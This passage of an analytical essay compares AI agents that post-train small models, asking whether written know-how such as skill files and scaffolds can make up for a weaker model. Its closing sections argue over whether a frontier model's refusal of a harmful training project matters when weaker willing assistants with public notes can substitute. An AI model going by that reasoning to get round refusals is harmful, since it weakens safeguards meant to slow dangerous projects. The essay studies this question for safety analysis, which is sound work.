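| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenCode | 12.1 | 19.6 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 19.7 | 23.4 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI | 23.2 | 26.9 | 3.7 |

In the same scaffold, the weaker model, DeepSeek, scored 19.6 with written expertise, and the stronger model, GPT-5.4, scored 19.7 without it. Switching from DeepSeek to GPT-5.4 added 7.6 points without the expertise and 3.8 with it. The expertise and the stronger model therefore mattered about equally here, and they were substitutes, since each added about half as much when the other was already present.

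The tie may be partly luck. Yu and colleagues give no error bars, and GPT-5.4's score varied by about 2.4 points between runs when PostTrainBench's developers tested it. The gains were also uneven. DeepSeek gained 13.6 points when it trained Gemma-3-4B but about 1 point with SmolLM3-3B, while GPT-5.4 did slightly worse with Gemma in both scaffolds.

Yu and colleagues also removed each of the four parts of the guidance in turn, with GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI as the agent and Qwen3-4B as the base model. The agent scored 26.7 with the command line alone, 32.6 with all four parts and 29.1 without the data instructions. It scored lower than with no guidance when it lacked planning and logging (24.1), the evaluation part (24.0) or the training part (20.2). An incomplete recipe may therefore be worse than none, although these differences could be noise. The parts do depend on one another. Without the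 training part, evaluation commands failed more often (12.0% against 7.6%), probably because the agent no longer saved its models in a consistent place.

### A tool that writes the data

In *ANDES*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-4.7, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, a tool for producing training data. GLM-4.7 describes an ability to teach and requests a number of examples. The tool picks suitable settings from almost 1,200 scenarios, writes questions and answers, and returns them with a report on how repetitive they are. GLM-4.7 uses the report to adjust its next request.

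With this tool GLM-4.7 scored 33.4 on PostTrainBench, compared with 23.2 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 28.6 for Opus 4.7 without it. (The paper also contains a comparison of 31.9 with 23.2, in a table for SmolLM3-3B alone. But the row for Opus 4.6 there repeats its average over all four base models, apparently by mistake.)

In the open-source scaffold OpenCode, GLM-4.7 scored 7.5, no better than the untrained models. Its score rose to 21.6 when Zhao and colleagues built a scaffold with helper agents for finding data and watching training runs, plus short written guides to the training process. That is within 2 points of Opus 4.6, so better software and basic written guidance made up for most of the difference between the models.

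ANDES added the other 11.8 points, but they are weaker evidence about know-how, because OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the training data. Rank and colleagues told agents to use OpenAI's models only for evaluation, so Opus 4.6 lacked a resource that GLM-4.7 had. ANDES raised the score for medical conversations from 9.7 to 31.5, and copying a larger model's answers helps a lot on that task. On the other hand, GLM-4.7 had an older GPU. A fair comparison would give Opus 4.6 the same tool, but Zhao and colleagues don't report one.

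*TrainExplorer* comes closer to isolating the effect of written experience. Its library of papers and its structured search helped the newer GLM-5.2 beat an unaided GPT-5.6 Sol by 39.0 to 36.2. On one of the four base models, removing the planning stage that draws on the library lowered the score by 5.3 points. If the drop were similar on the other three, GLM-5.2 would score about 34 without the library and fall behind GPT-5.6 Sol.

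The library may also have made *TrainExplorer*'s agent less likely to stick to a failing plan. The agent changed its training objective or data source from one run to the next 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for an agent in ordinary Claude Code. The skill library that Lim and colleagues supplied had no such effect, perhaps because it mostly covered how to carry out a method. *TrainExplorer*'s agent, by contrast, has to list alternative methods before it starts, and its procedure then calls for a new proposal each round.

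### Skill files

The usual way to give an agent written know-how is a skill file, a set of instructions that it loads when a task requires them. In 2026, for example, NVIDIA published three skill files for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5. One explains where to put large files on a rented GPU machine and how to handle passwords. Another has the agent keep a diary so it can resume work after a lost connection. The third sets out how to run experiments, starting with a baseline and recording every attempt.

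With these files, Codex built a task in which a model counts coloured stars in a picture, then trained a small vision model on it. The model's accuracy rose from 25.0% to 96.9%. NVIDIA reports no run without the files, so it is unknown how much they helped, but they contain the kind of information a new engineer would ask a colleague for. A more capable agent could work out some of it by inspecting the machine, but it couldn't deduce which measurements the team trusts.

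Tests on other kinds of work show that such files can make up for a weaker model. In *SkillsBench* (2026), which covers 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and software, carefully prepared skills raised the success rate by an average of 16.6 percentage points, with gains ranging from 4.1 to 25.7 points across the combinations. Concise instructions worked better than exhaustive documentation. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that in an earlier version of the test, Claude Haiku 4.5 with skills succeeded on 27.7% of tasks, while the much larger Opus 4.5 without them succeeded on 22.0%.

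*Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) found the opposite. The choice of model had the largest effect, and getting a higher success rate meant paying for a larger one. The paper contrasts this with SKILLER, a project in which a small model with an optimized skill beat a larger model. SKILLER improved its skill using the results of many runs, whereas the shortened skills came from a single rewrite without testing. A skill good enough to replace a better model may therefore take many experiments to write.

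### GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 on equal terms

Most of these comparisons change both the notes and the software. In a more even comparison, Lim and colleagues also had three unaided agents post-train the same 1.7-billion-parameter model with the same budget. Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both worked in Claude Code, while GPT-5.2 used Codex CLI.

| Agent | GSM8K | HumanEval | AIME 2025 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
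| Opus 4.6 | 64.7 | 32.0 | 3.3 | 48.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 49.5 | 44.5 | 3.3 | 47.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 43.4 | 13.4 | 0.0 | 23.5% |

Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 look equal only because their differences cancel out. Opus 4.6 was 15 points ahead on grade-school maths and GLM-5.2 was 12.5 points ahead on Python functions. The difference in gap closed also has a standard error of about 6 percentage points because scores varied between runs, so either agent could really be ten points better.

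It is also unclear whether GLM-5.2 is the weaker trainer. It is a newer model, and it scored 31.7 on PostTrainBench in Claude Code, compared with 23.2 for Opus 4.6. The result therefore shows that a model from another company can do this job about as well as Opus 4.6, which matters if Opus 4.6 refuses to do it. It doesn't show that know-how made up for a lack of ability, because neither agent was given any experience to draw on.

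Lim and colleagues gave the journal, skill library and evaluator only to Opus 4.6, which then closed 75.1% of the gap, so there is no score for GLM-5.2 with these aids. If GLM-5.2 gained even a tenth as much from them, it would score slightly higher than the unaided Opus 4.6. But anyone who has the aids could also give them to Opus 4.6, so it is fairer to compare the two agents when both have them.

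### Is there a threshold?

Perhaps notes only help an agent that is already fairly capable. An agent that can't get a training script to run can't use advice about learning rates. On this hypothesis, intelligence limits results up to some threshold of capability, and know-how limits them above it. The gain from notes should then be close to zero for weak agents, rise sharply at the threshold and stay large for stronger ones. Above the threshold, switching to a better model should add little.

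Some evidence suggests that know-how does not make up for a weak agent. Yu and colleagues tried smaller models such as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the agent and found their performance "subpar", though they give no figures. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) found that NVIDIA's Nemotron models barely benefited from skill files.

But other weak agents improved a great deal without becoming more intelligent. GLM-4.7 scored zero in OpenCode and 21.6 in a scaffold built for the task. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a later model of the same size as the one that disappointed Yu and colleagues, more than doubled its score after Gao and colleagues fine-tuned it on successful sessions. Its scaffold already included written guidance, so the model seems to have needed training on examples rather than written advice. If models must pass some threshold before they can use notes, training can apparently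 get a small model past it.

The results for stronger agents are mixed. AutoTrainess helped GPT-5.4 half as much as it helped DeepSeek, and GPT-5.4 still scored 3.8 points higher when both had the expertise. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* also found larger relative gains for the smaller models in the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Know-how therefore seems to substitute for capability gradually rather than at a threshold. But GLM-5.2 gained 7.3 points from *TrainExplorer*, twice what GPT-5.4 gained from AutoTrainess, although GLM-5.2 was the better trainer to begin with. Skill files added only 7.1 points for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, a recent and capable model. Some models may be worse at following the skill files they are given.

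Every study used different notes, so these gains shouldn't be plotted on one curve, but a sharp threshold seems unlikely. More plausibly, an agent needs to be reliable enough to finish a training run, and notes then help less as the agent improves. For post-training, this pattern is still a guess, because none of the post-training studies reports results for the same notes with more than a few agents. *SkillsBench* gave the same skills to 18 combinations of model and software, but for other kinds of work.

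### The argument that a refusal changes little

Suppose someone asks a frontier model to help with a harmful training project and it refuses. One could argue that this makes little difference:

1. Above a modest level of ability, know-how is what limits post-training.
2. People can write that know-how down in a form that weaker assistants can use.
3. Enough of it is already public.
4. So a weaker assistant with public know-how can do nearly as well as the frontier model, and the refusal changes little.

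The argument also depends on at least one sufficiently capable assistant being willing to help. If every such assistant refused, the conclusion would be false even if the first three premises were true.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, gives a small example of one model substituting for another. When Claude Fable 5 declined questions in independent tests, including science questions it had flagged as cybersecurity or biology, the older Opus 4.8 answered them instead. The combination still ranked at or near the top. Anthropic designed this fallback, and Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, so nobody bypassed a refusal. But the example suggests that the second-best model is sometimes nearly as good.

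The first premise rests on tests with small models. PostTrainBench uses models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, one GPU and one skill at a time, and *TrainExplorer* acknowledges that its results may not extend to larger models, many GPUs or general-purpose training. Large runs fail in ways that know-how files may not cover, and the assistant then has to reason. But mistakes also cost more in large runs, which makes know-how more valuable, so it isn't clear whether know-how or intelligence matters more at that scale. The small scale of the tests is less of a problem for a project that needs only a small model with one narrow skill, because the tests resemble that case.

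The second premise is plausible, since most know-how about training seems to be unwritten but possible to write down. The difficulty is finding someone to write it. *SoK* reports that skills models wrote for themselves lowered success by 1.3 points on average, and that success fell by 5.0 to 13.3 points when a language model shortened existing skills. So an experienced person may have to write the file and test it on the weaker assistant, and someone who can do that has less need of an assistant.

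*The third premise* is true of much know-how. The libraries used in *TrainExplorer* and in the experiment by Lim and colleagues both came from public documents. But leading laboratories don't publish their best data, their full recipes or much of the software that runs them. *TrainExplorer* also warns that its library may give too little guidance in fields with few papers, and there may be few papers on what a harmful project is trying to do.

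An agent also has to find public know-how before using it. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) had agents search a collection of 34,000 skills. When the collection didn't include skills prepared for the task, the agents struggled to adapt more general ones, and their results were close to those of agents with no skills. An agent that finds only part of a recipe may do even worse, as GPT-5.4 did when Yu and colleagues removed parts of AutoTrainess.

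Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion depends on the assumption that the frontier model supplies only intelligence. The model was also trained on the manuals, papers and bug reports, and its developer may have trained it on jobs much like this one. A user who gets its help doesn't have to know which note to look for. If the model refuses to help, the user has to replace both its know-how and its intelligence.

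Judging roughly from the AutoTrainess scores, a user who lost access to GPT-5.4 and fell back on DeepSeek would lose 7.6 points without written expertise, and half that, 3.8 points, if both models had the same expertise. Someone defending the argument could reply that weaker models were trained on most of the same public text. In that case, the refusal withholds only what the frontier model learned from private data and from practice, and outsiders can't tell how much that is.

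### Preventing a project and slowing it

"Changes little" can mean that the project still succeeds eventually, or that it succeeds about as quickly and cheaply as before. A refusal could double a project's cost without preventing it.

Whether a delay turns into prevention depends on how many attempts the group can afford. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

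1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

As an invented example, suppose p is 20% with the frontier model and 10% with a weaker assistant and good notes. A group that can make 3 attempts succeeds 49% of the time with the frontier model and 27% without it, so the refusal prevents almost half of the projects that would have succeeded. A group that can make 30 attempts succeeds 99.9% of the time with the frontier model and 96% without it. The refusal then prevents very few successes, but it raises the average number of attempts needed for the first success from 5 to 10, if the group keeps going until it succeeds.

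Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from their failures. A group that learns quickly loses less time to a refusal, while one that can't tell why its runs fail may give up early. Refusals should therefore matter most for inexperienced groups with small budgets and least for experienced teams with plenty of compute.

A delay is useful only if somebody uses the time, for instance to notice the project or prepare for its result. It lasts only as long as the refusing model stays well ahead of the best willing assistant. If several developers' models refuse, the user has to fall back on a much weaker one, perhaps one that can't make good use of notes. But developers can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, so the best willing assistant can improve over time and won't get worse.
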